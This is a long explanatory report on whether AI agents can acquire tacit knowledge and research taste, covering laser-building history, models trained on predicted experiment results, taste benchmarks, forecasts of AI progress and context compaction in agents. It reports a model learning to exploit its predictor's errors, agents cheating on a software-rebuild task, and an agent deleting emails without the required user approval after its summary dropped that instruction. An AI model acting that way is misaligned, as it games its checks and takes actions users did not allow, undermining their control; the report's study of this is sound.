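The agents in the shadow evaluations seemed to lack judgment that a good researcher brings to a project on the first day. A developer could try to train this judgment into the next model, but a lot of what experienced researchers know never gets into the text that models learn from. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that practitioners have not written down, or cannot. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd.

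### How the laser builders learned

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Anyone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had recruited someone from one. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

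Secrecy was part of the problem. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to show that you have built the device, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so the visitors didn't learn about anything they hadn't thought to ask.

Even scientists who wanted to help did not always know which details mattered. The laser had a capacitor about the size of a car battery, and anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the wire from the bench to the electrode was then too long for the laser to work. Physicists who had seen a working laser copied its layout, with the capacitor just above the electrode, so theirs could work even if nobody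 understood why. In another case, the source laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One laboratory found them impossible to make, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

Collins later decided that the laser builders could have written down much of what they knew. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls such knowledge *relational*, meaning that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that another person needs it. *Somatic* knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle, and Collins thinks people could in principle spell this out too. *Collective* knowledge belongs to a group. For instance, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how imperfect a loaf can be depends on standards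 that bakers and customers share. Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

The laser study therefore suggests that writers leave out things a newcomer needs, often without noticing. It is only weak evidence that research depends on knowledge nobody could write down.

Somatic knowledge, or bodily skill, hardly matters in AI research, because the apparatus is mostly software. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes a Russian physicist who greased a silk thread for an experiment by running it behind his ear. Nobody could specify the right amount of grease. A copied training program rarely has this problem, because with the same data and settings it normally gives nearly the same result elsewhere.

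AI researchers' unwritten knowledge is mostly judgment about results. The table gives four examples. A *loss spike* is a sudden jump in a model's prediction error during training, which may pass harmlessly or ruin the run. A *baseline* is an existing method that a paper compares with its own.

| What an experienced researcher may know | Why it stays unwritten | What might teach it to a model |
|---|---|---|
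| Which loss spikes to ignore | The log shows the spike, but not why someone let the run continue | Logs of many runs, including those that later failed |
| Which baselines are weak | Saying so annoys colleagues, and tuning someone else's method earns little credit | Reruns of older methods with proper tuning |
| Which small-scale gains vanish at scale | Companies keep the results of their large runs secret | Results for the same change in small and large models |
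| Which colleague's result to trust | It would be rude to write down, and depends partly on having worked with the person | Records of whose results held up |

Researchers' knowledge about spikes, baselines and scale is largely relational, because they could write most of it down. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for some training choices. One of its reference cards covers how far to lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Changing the schedule helped in all 15 runs with the OLMo-3 family of models, but in only one of eight with the Marin family. According to the card, the likely reason is that Marin's standard recipe already lowers the rate to about zero. This can be written in two sentences, although a practitioner might take months to pick it up.

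Trust in a result is harder to record. The Russian physicist's group had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time once set ringing, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory could reproduce the measurement. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow. They never saw a successful measurement, but the Russians worked so carefully that the team became convinced the result was real. They kept trying through about a year of failures and succeeded in 1999. By contrast, in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a method that others had already shown to work.

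As a partial remedy, Collins suggests that papers state how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes, so that readers would know how long to keep trying. In AI research, software could collect these numbers automatically.

### What models can learn from published text

Pretraining gives a model more of this know-how than formal papers alone would. Public code comes with a history of changes, including some that programmers later reversed. In issue threads, people report that a method crashes on certain hardware, and others reply with a fix. Some open projects also publish logs of their training runs, which describe loss spikes and how people responded to them.

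But most failed experiments and most results from inside AI companies never become public. The public record is therefore mainly about ideas that worked, and a model trained on it may underestimate how often plausible ideas fail. The model also has no information about work done after its training data ended, unless somebody includes that work in its context.

Collins and Thorne think the absence of conversation matters more. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that criticised the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all chose to ignore it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and because it resembled papers by people who reject relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking in small groups, which language models cannot join.

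Several of the physicists' reasons, such as an obscure journal and an author with few achievements, seem fairly easy to find in text. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources. But they object that a rule based on what most papers say would also reject every radical idea at the start, whereas physicists sometimes consider a strange claim because they respect the person making it.

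They also accept that developers could add speech to the training data, but they consider this dangerous because scientific groups control who takes part in their discussions, and a model learning from all speech would have no such filter. This is less of a worry for an AI company that records its own researchers, who are already a closed group of experts. Much of their conversation is written anyway, and Anthropic has already searched its Slack messages to measure how much of its research Claude leads.

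### Predicting which idea will work

In 2025 Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether training could give a model some of an expert's intuition about what will work. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, they collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and removed the results. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method had done better on more of the paper's tests. They then tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's original training data ended.

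This training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 52% to 77%. Its pretraining data presumably included many AI papers, but the model could not use them to predict results until it was trained on known outcomes. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only from 45% to 54%. Its pretraining data ended in 2021, which may partly explain the smaller gain, though it was also less capable in general.

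Training on explanations did not work. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning, kept the examples that led to right answers and trained the model on those. The trained model was only 48% accurate. They suspect the reasoning was poor because the model had mostly been guessing. The version that reached 77% learned from the outcomes alone and, like an expert with a good hunch, gives no reasons for its choices.

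The system's lead over human experts is less impressive than it first looks. On 45 difficult pairs, the system chose correctly 29 times, while majority votes by groups of five researchers were right 22 times. But if only the best researcher on each topic had judged its pairs, the score would have been 27. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and judged other people's ideas rather than a project they knew well. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

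Wen and colleagues checked whether the system relied on superficial clues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead it to pick them. They also tested hundreds of other possible clues suggested by a language model, such as how specialised an idea was. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a clue pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser, so superficial clues probably explain only part of its success. A bigger limitation is that all the training pairs came from published papers, so the system could learn which of two publishable methods was better, but not much about projects that failed completely.

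A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models with similar training could match or beat leading models at comparing ideas. It did not show whether this helps anyone choose better projects.

### Training a model to propose experiments

Lin and colleagues trained a model to come up with experiments as well as judge them. They used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The model reads a description of a small language model and its training recipe, along with the results of up to eight earlier experiments, and proposes a change to the recipe. The measure of success is

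gain = loss with the standard recipe − loss with the proposed change,

so a positive gain means that the change helped.

Reinforcement learning normally requires a score for every attempt. Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical training run would involve 25,600 proposals. If testing each one took 45 GPU-hours, the total would be 1,152,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of more than $16 million. They therefore had another model predict most of the results, an approach they took from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which found that records of real experiments improve such predictions. The method works like this:

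1. The researchers run 100 real experiments and give the records to the predictor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, whose weights stay frozen.
2. Qwen suggests eight changes for each of many research situations.
3. The predictor estimates the gain from each change.
4. Training makes Qwen more likely to propose changes with high predicted gains. The score includes a bonus for variety and a penalty for repetition.
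5. From time to time, the researchers run some of the proposals that the predictor rates most highly and add the true results to its records.

They did the last step three times, bringing the total to 200 real experiments. They then tested Qwen on ten tasks it had not trained on, and this time ran every valid proposal as a real experiment. The table shows the results for models that generate text from left to right, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte.

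| Source of the proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen with 300 experiment records in its context | 4.0 | 41% |
| Qwen trained to imitate 300 past proposals | −12.2 | 72% |
| Qwen trained to imitate only the successful ones | −23.0 | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with the 300 records | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen after reinforcement learning | 17.1 | 39% |

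The trained Qwen made better proposals than GPT-6 Sol, the much stronger model that had been scoring it. Qwen's proposals lowered the loss by an average of 1.3%. It also ranked first on *diffusion* models, which fill in missing words in a flexible order. The whole procedure cost about $56,000, slightly less than running the 300 experiments behind the table's other rows.

Imitating past proposals made Qwen worse, but a lab's record of its researchers' best ideas would probably be more useful. Lin and colleagues had chosen the proposals to cover many types of change, and most of them did not help. There were also only a few hundred examples, of which just 114 were successful.

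Qwen did learn some of the local know-how that practitioners have. One optimiser, the part of a training program that determines how the weights change, improved OLMo-3 and Qwen3 models almost every time but badly damaged NanoChat models. By the end of training, Qwen was suggesting this optimiser in 78% of its proposals for OLMo-3 and never for NanoChat.

But the gains were uneven, and much of Qwen's lead came from tasks involving the Qwen3 family. Without those tasks, its average gain on left-to-right models was 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative, and on NanoChat its proposals made results slightly worse on average. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues trained a model without any Qwen3 experiments, and its gain on that family was still more than twice that of GPT-6 Sol. This is good evidence that the skill transfers to some extent, but OLMo-3 and Marin use the same training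 data and tests as Qwen3, so Qwen3 was not entirely new to the model.

### Learning the predictor's mistakes

Training on predicted results also teaches a model to exploit the predictor's errors. If the predictor overrates a change, reinforcement learning makes the model choose that change more often, whether or not it works.

Lin and colleagues saw this happen with a change to how much text a NanoChat model processes before each update to its weights. The predictor had no record of anyone trying the change and predicted that it would help, but it did harm. In a version of the study where the predictor received no new results, the share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from about 30% to 79%. In the main version, the researchers tested seven such proposals at their first check, and five made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change lower ratings, and its share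 eventually fell to 8%.

The same problem appeared across the left-to-right models. Early in training, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. Without new results, its accuracy eventually fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing. This happened because Qwen had learned to make the sort of proposal that the predictor ranked incorrectly, not because the predictor had changed. With regular checks, accuracy was still 61% at the end, but about a third of the proposals that training encouraged were worse than their group's average.

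It also matters which proposals the researchers check. When they picked proposals at random, one in the first batch happened to improve an OLMo model by 1.4%. From this result, the predictor learned to rate the change highly in general. Qwen then included the change in more than half of its proposals for the OLMo test tasks, where it usually did harm. Checking the proposals that the predictor rated most highly worked better, because training was about to reinforce those.

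Predictions can therefore help researchers learn much more from a few real experiments, but they cannot replace those experiments. In this study, real experiments were affordable because the models were small, with at most 486 million weights in the final test. An AI company that wanted to teach a model which improvements still help at larger scales would need to check some predictions with much larger runs, and it could afford far fewer of those. Lin and colleagues also tested single proposals within a range of settings that people had chosen, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model could learn to direct a whole project.

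### Missing data or missing experience?

One view is that AI models lack tacit knowledge mostly because little training data demonstrates it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, takes roughly this position in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It notes that data on coding is plentiful but much less data demonstrates research taste. AI companies could fill the gap by recording their researchers' screens or building practice tasks for many parts of the job. They also have complete access to the workplace, so they can study an agent's mistakes and write demonstrations to correct them.

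The opposing view is that people acquire some knowledge only by taking part. Collins and Thorne doubt that a model could become an expert just by listening to experts. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to understand their field, but could not make all of their judgments because he had no general training in physics. On this view, recordings would help only as part of something like an apprenticeship, with the right experiences in the right order.

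Language is a good counterexample to the strongest version of this view. In his 2001 study, Collins used speaking one's native language as an example of knowledge that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write fluently from text, without anyone giving them the rules. So a model may also be able to learn what experts cannot put into words, given enough examples of what they do.

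Collins and Thorne would reply that a model's apparent progress mostly reflects what people have written in the meantime. That may explain why models improve on well-known puzzles, but it does not explain the AI-generated refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis, because no human had written that proof. It also does not explain Qwen's improvement, which came from experiments.

The disagreement is then about whether enough examples with reliable outcomes exist. For optimisers and learning rates, a lab can produce them on demand. It can also change one setting at a time to find out which details matter. This was much harder for the laser builders. But a lab makes few decisions about which research programme deserves a year of work, and it usually doesn't find out what the rejected programme would have achieved. Human experts also have few such examples, but if Sutskever is right that people generalise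 much better than models, they can learn more from each one.

Recording this knowledge may become easier as agents take over more of the work, because the scaffold can save everything they read and write. However, both sides expect new techniques to bring new unwritten knowledge. Collins and Thorne argue that any science that is still advancing has some know-how that has not yet reached the literature. Forethought calls a similar effect a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the standard design for language models, from millions of explanations and programs, but a newly invented replacement may have only a few papers about it. Forethought expects AI companies to respond by generating large numbers of practice examples, which would slow progress without stopping it. Until another model has been trained on those examples, frozen models are likely to be weakest on the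 newest methods.

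## Can a frozen model judge which experiments are worth running?

An agent can write fifteen ideas for an experiment in minutes, but running them all may take days of computing time. Choosing well among them lets a lab get more from its *experiment compute*, the computing power available for research runs. *Research taste* is skill at choosing problems and experiments that are worth the resources they take. For experiments, one way to measure it is the expected gain per unit of experiment compute. By this measure, a researcher who achieves the same improvement as another with half the compute has twice the taste.

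Choosing a research problem is a different skill from choosing experiments. A team working on sparse attention needs taste to pick the next variant to test, but someone first had to decide that sparse attention was worth the team's time. Most of the evidence on frozen models is about choosing experiments, because a lab can go back and run experiments it rejected but can rarely do the same for whole research programmes.

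### What a good ranking is worth

Suppose a lab has fifteen proposals and can run only one. The true gains follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so most proposals are close to average and a few are much better or worse. A frozen model scores the proposals in advance, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true gains, where 0 would be guesswork and 1 would be perfect. If the lab runs the model's first choice, then on average

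gain above the average proposal = correlation × expected best of fifteen = 0.5 × 1.74 ≈ 0.87 standard deviations.

A lab with no ranking could instead run three proposals picked at random and keep the best. That proposal would be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the model's mediocre ranking helps about as much as tripling the compute. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

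| Correlation with true gains | Pairs ranked correctly | Average gain (standard deviations) | Random runs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.43 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.87 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 1.30 | 6 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.74 | 15 |

More proposals also help, even if the model's judgment stays the same. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with actual results, its top pick from a hundred proposals will be, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, about as good as the best of six experiments chosen at random. Frozen models can easily generate proposals, so they can partly make up for weak judgment by generating more of them.

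The example assumes that the proposals are independent, that they all take the same resources to run and that the lab can measure each result without error. It also assumes that the model's scores and the gains are jointly normally distributed. This last assumption may be badly wrong for real research. If one idea in a thousand is worth more than all the others together, a model could rank ordinary ideas well and still miss that one. The gain is also measured relative to the average proposal, which may make things worse, as most of Qwen's proposals did before Lin and colleagues trained it.

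### A tournament among fifteen programs

Researchers at Meta and their academic partners tested this kind of choice inside a working research agent. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with its weights frozen. The agent writes programs that train models on tasks such as language problems and forecasting, and each step of its search works like this:

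1. The agent takes the best program it has found so far.
2. Qwen writes 15 separate modifications of it.
3. Qwen compares the modifications two at a time, looking at their plans, their code and the scores of earlier programs. The winner of each comparison goes through to the next round until one is left.
4. The agent runs only that one and adds its score to the record.

A knockout of this kind takes 14 comparisons. Foster and colleagues chose it because language models were unreliable at predicting a program's actual score. Picking the better of two programs is easier, and it is all the agent needs.

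The test covered 20 tasks, and the agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each. A score of 0 means the worst result any agent had achieved, and 1 means the best published result. The agent averaged 0.684 when modifications were picked at random and 0.711 with the knockout. The same model wrote and judged the modifications in both cases, so the improvement did not come from a stronger model or from any change to the weights.

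In another version, an agent could run pilot experiments for up to five minutes before choosing a modification, typically by training on less data or for fewer rounds. This raised the score to 0.729. To set a ceiling, Foster and colleagues ran all 15 modifications at every step, kept the best and counted only that one against the agent's budget. This gave 0.748, so the pilots achieved about 70% of the possible improvement and the knockout alone about 40%.

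Pilots helped because they replaced some guesswork with evidence. In separate tests on pairs of past programs, leading models that only read the material picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time, close to the accuracy implied by a correlation of 0.5. With five minutes of pilots, accuracy was 79%, and four hours raised it only to 84%. These figures exclude nearly tied pairs, so accuracy on all pairs would be lower. Some shortcuts also misled the agent, such as dropping the learning-rate schedule, which made pilots much worse at predicting the full result.

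The agent matched the unguided 24-hour result in 14.9 hours with the knockout alone and in 15.5 hours with pilots, which use up some of the time they save. This is a speed-up of about 1.6 times, well short of the threefold saving in the example. Part of the reason is probably that extra runs are worth more to a searching agent, which can build on each result, than to the lab in the example, which keeps only the best of its three random runs. The advantage was also inconsistent. A randomly chosen run with either method beat a randomly chosen run without it about 59% of the time, and the margin of error extended almost down to 50%.

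A lab can also save compute by stopping weak runs early. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether models could predict which of a set of training runs would finish best when the runs were a fifth complete. The models were given the changes made in each run and its progress so far. In pretraining, following GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts took 33.5% to 42.6% less compute than the usual approach of keeping the current leaders, and the chosen run finished very close to the best. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts brought no improvement. The judgment of frozen models may therefore be useful in one part of AI development but of little use in another.

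### Anthropic's next-step test

Meta's agent chose between programs that it could later score. Anthropic has tested less clear-cut choices, using records of its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. The problems included why a training run kept crashing and why a model did badly on a benchmark. In each of 129 sessions or parts of sessions, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a direction that led away from the eventual answer. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

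The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. The figure was 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so this does not show that Mythos Preview has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a model and a researcher each choose badly one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated. Although they are equally good, the model will choose well in 80% of the cases where the researcher chose badly. By that standard even 64% is not especially high, although the real moments were probably hard for anyone, which would lower the model's share.

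Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This set has the opposite bias, since it contains only the researchers' successes. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions half the time across a mixture of the two sets only if more than two-thirds of the moments were detours. Anthropic does not report how common detours are, so we can't infer from either percentage whether the model or the researcher would usually choose better.

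The 127 strong moments were meant as a check on the judge, which might favour suggestions from its own family of models. The judge preferred the researcher's move four times out of five, so it does not always side with Claude. But it could still make subtler errors. It could see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge had to predict the result. It could easily prefer a plausible suggestion that would have failed for some unexpected reason to a choice that was known to have been a detour.

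The comparison between models is more trustworthy because they were all tested on the same moments. Each percentage is uncertain by about eight points either way, but the models released between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview also scored between them, which is consistent with a real improvement. The models had only the record of the session, while the researchers could also use whatever else they knew about the project. Some of the researchers' strong moves may have depended on that knowledge. Anthropic could check this by giving the models the project's earlier records and repeating the test on the 127 strong moments.

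### Has taste improved between generations?

The longest record of improvement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. To separate taste from programming skill, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, does all the programming. Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, allows 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work with the same coding agent under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

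They measure taste as a *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach it.

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 had 0.07. Opus 4.8 reached 0.84, and Opus 5.5, the best model tested, reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run by a human expert, including pay.

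No model in this series learned on the job from one task to the next, so the improvement came from training better models. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. However, the quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be right because scores in such projects usually rise quickly and then flatten. A model that ends slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier, so a small gain in quality can appear as a large saving in compute.

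These results look much better than those of the shadow evaluations, in which agents gave up exploring within hours. One likely reason is that TasteVal gives the model a reliable score after each successful experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score in four of the tasks, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score, and four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. But both models tested this way lost about half of their multiplier or more, which suggests that part of their apparent taste depends on someone else deciding what to measure.

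The models also had trouble deciding which results to believe. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. People could put the experts' habit into an agent's instructions.

Extra thinking may substitute for some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the scaffold so that Opus 5 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often wrote down numerical predictions and rules for when to stop a run. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high and it cost 53% more, though the margin of error included no improvement. The change could still be worthwhile for a lab short of GPUs for experiments.

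None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions did not either, and most of them combined published methods. So the tests show that frozen models can now choose well among known ideas and adaptations of them, but they provide little evidence about whether models or human experts can find a new kind of method.

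### Choosing the question

In Meta's and Anthropic's tests, as in TasteVal, people had already decided what to work on, so the tests don't cover choosing a research agenda.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models each read seven recent papers on language technology, proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper and ranked them before any were run. Other agents then ran the experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results. The models' first choice was also the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the models did not do measurably better than if they had always chosen the first experiment they wrote down.

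Most of the proposals were sensible but close to the original paper. About two-thirds built on it, a quarter checked its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all four of the larger models wrote down the same check first, whether they worked alone or as a team. A lab that runs thousands of copies of one model may therefore keep getting the same suggestions. Kanke did not compare the agents with human researchers, and the agents had little reason to rank their proposals carefully because every one would be run.

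Whole research proposals are even harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) asked models which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and the other leading models did no better than chance. The estimate for human experts was 77%.

That gap is less clear than it looks, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher had a strong and confident preference after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Before the discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time across all levels of confidence, barely more than chance. The answers counted as right were also opinions, since nobody carried out the research. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, ranked papers by how quickly they gathered citations instead of relying on opinions, but papers on fashionable topics also gather citations quickly. If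 experts cannot agree on which projects are worth doing, developers will find it hard to train this part of taste into a model, or to tell whether they have succeeded.

### Taste in a forecast of AI progress

Some forecasts of how fast AI could improve depend heavily on taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, treats coding and taste as separate skills. In this model, automating coding lets a lab run experiments faster, but experiment compute soon becomes the limit. Better taste then matters more because it increases the value of each experiment the lab runs.

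The model measures taste by value per selected experiment. In the original version, the best researcher at a leading AI company gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median one. The model assumes that this value keeps growing exponentially beyond the human range. If the best researcher is about three standard deviations above the median, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times (3.7³) as much value per experiment as the median researcher. No one has observed a researcher with close to that much taste, and experiments that good may not exist.

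In this forecast, an AI system's research taste depends on its *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. Taste therefore improves when a better model arrives, but not as an agent spends months on a project. The forecast treats learning between model generations as sufficient, at least for taste.

Better taste then speeds up research, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the speed of AI research takes less time than the one before, even with no more compute and no further progress in coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", and it happened in 38% of the project's December 2025 simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

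These numbers rested largely on judgment, because nobody had measured taste directly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the forecasters, after seeing early results from TasteVal, raised the assumed rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 and the advantage of the best researcher from 3.7 to 4. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a much larger change to another forecaster's August 2026 settings. They entered the rate at which the compute multiplier has risen since December 2025, and the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%.

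They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste in experiments on one GPU improves at the same rate as taste in a frontier lab, and that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments. The near-chance scores on safety proposals are a reason to doubt the second assumption, but experts disagree so much that this kind of test could also miss real progress.

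## Can logs, long contexts and retrieval replace months of project memory?

A researcher who has spent six months on sparse attention judges a new idea partly by what happened to earlier ideas. An agent with frozen weights has to rely on stored notes. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) counts using such notes as a form of continual learning. How well it works depends on how much of the project's history is lost when it is written down, shortened and read back.

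### How a project passes from one session to the next

Suppose an agent is several weeks into the sparse attention project. Its scaffold carries the work forward roughly like this:

1. The agent reads files, runs commands and starts experiments, and all of this text collects in its context window.
2. Along the way it saves code and results to disk and adds entries to a research log.
3. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold asks the model to summarise the work so far. It then discards the old context and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*.
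4. Later, the agent searches the log and files for anything that bears on its current problem and copies what it finds into the window.
5. The model reasons over the summary and the retrieved entries, and decides what to do next.

AI companies sell tools for this. For example, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a memory tool and automatic context editing. *RECAP* (2026) gives a typical summary instruction, which tells the model to write a concise handoff for another agent, covering progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and critical data. The new context then contains the original task, the summary and only the latest action with its result.

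Information can be lost at every step. The agent may never log a detail that seemed unimportant, such as which copy of the test data it used for one run. Compaction loses more because, as *KVMem* (2026) points out, the model must choose what to keep before anyone knows what later work will require.

A type of sparse attention might score badly because the idea is poor or because of a bug. In either case, compaction might reduce the history to "variant B did worse than the baseline, so moved on to variant C". An agent that has only this summary can't tell which explanation is right, so it has no basis for deciding whether variant B deserves another try. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that whatever compaction discards doesn't reach the model later in the session. The agent can get it back only if there is a copy on disk and it knows to look.

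Searching the log can fail as well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested memory systems including Mem0, which extracts short memories as the agent works and retrieves the ten most relevant for each new step. The memory the agent needs might rank lower than that. A search prompted by a strange score in August may also miss an April entry about a fault in the data, because the two have little in common, even if the fault explains the score. And even when the search finds the right entry, the agent can fail to use it.

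### Six months in tokens

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on long tasks such as replicating research papers and post-training small language models. The runs had time limits of six to ten hours. When the scaffold compacted the context at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average. A run therefore produced roughly

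15 × 160,000 = 2.4 million to 28 × 160,000 ≈ 4.5 million tokens.

The true figure is slightly lower, because each new context starts with a summary. If one run equals one working day, six months (130 working days) would produce 310 to 580 million tokens. An agent that also worked nights and weekends would produce several times as much.

Most of that text is not worth keeping, since it includes routine program output and files that were read repeatedly. *When Memories Get Good* describes a hypothetical model that uses 500,000 tokens on each task and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about it. If half of a one-million-token context window is reserved for the current task, the notes from ten tasks a day would fill the other half in 50 days.

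Experimental results can be even more compact. For one set of predictions, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* put 536 experiment records into a one-million-token window, so the records averaged fewer than 1,900 tokens each. The experiments had used about 39,000 GPU-hours.

| What the agent keeps | Tokens | Share that fits in a one-million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it read and wrote in 130 working days | 310 to 580 million | 0.2% to 0.3% |
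| 1,000 tokens of notes on each of ten tasks a day | 1.3 million | 77% |
| Records of 536 experiments | Under 1 million | All |

Context windows may grow. *MSA* (2026) describes an experimental design with a memory of 100 million tokens, which would hold between a sixth and a third of the full record. Its score on a question-answering test fell by only 8.8% as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. But answering questions from stored text is easier than running a project from it. For now, an agent has to shrink its history several hundredfold, and how well it remembers depends on what it keeps.

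### What the summaries leave out

Compaction lowered scores surprisingly little in Salle and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the scaffold compacted their contexts often or rarely. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score for replicating papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the most frequent compaction.

Salle and colleagues think the newer models held up because the tasks had fixed goals and the agents' progress was saved on disk, so they could reread whatever they had lost. Saving the full old context to disk as well did not improve results further. AI research shares some of these features, since its code and results are also files.

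Summaries preserved rules less reliably. In one task, agents had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the existing program. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the model had instructions from the scaffold to preserve constraints. Each summary builds on the one before, so a dropped rule doesn't come back. Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents cheated on this task, but they began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain it.

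Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found clearer evidence that such losses change behaviour. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

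In their wider tests, which included long research sessions, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions. That figure is probably too low for the best current agents, because most of the models that wrote the summaries were fairly small. When Salle and colleagues examined real coding sessions, the summaries kept 81% of what users asked for. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

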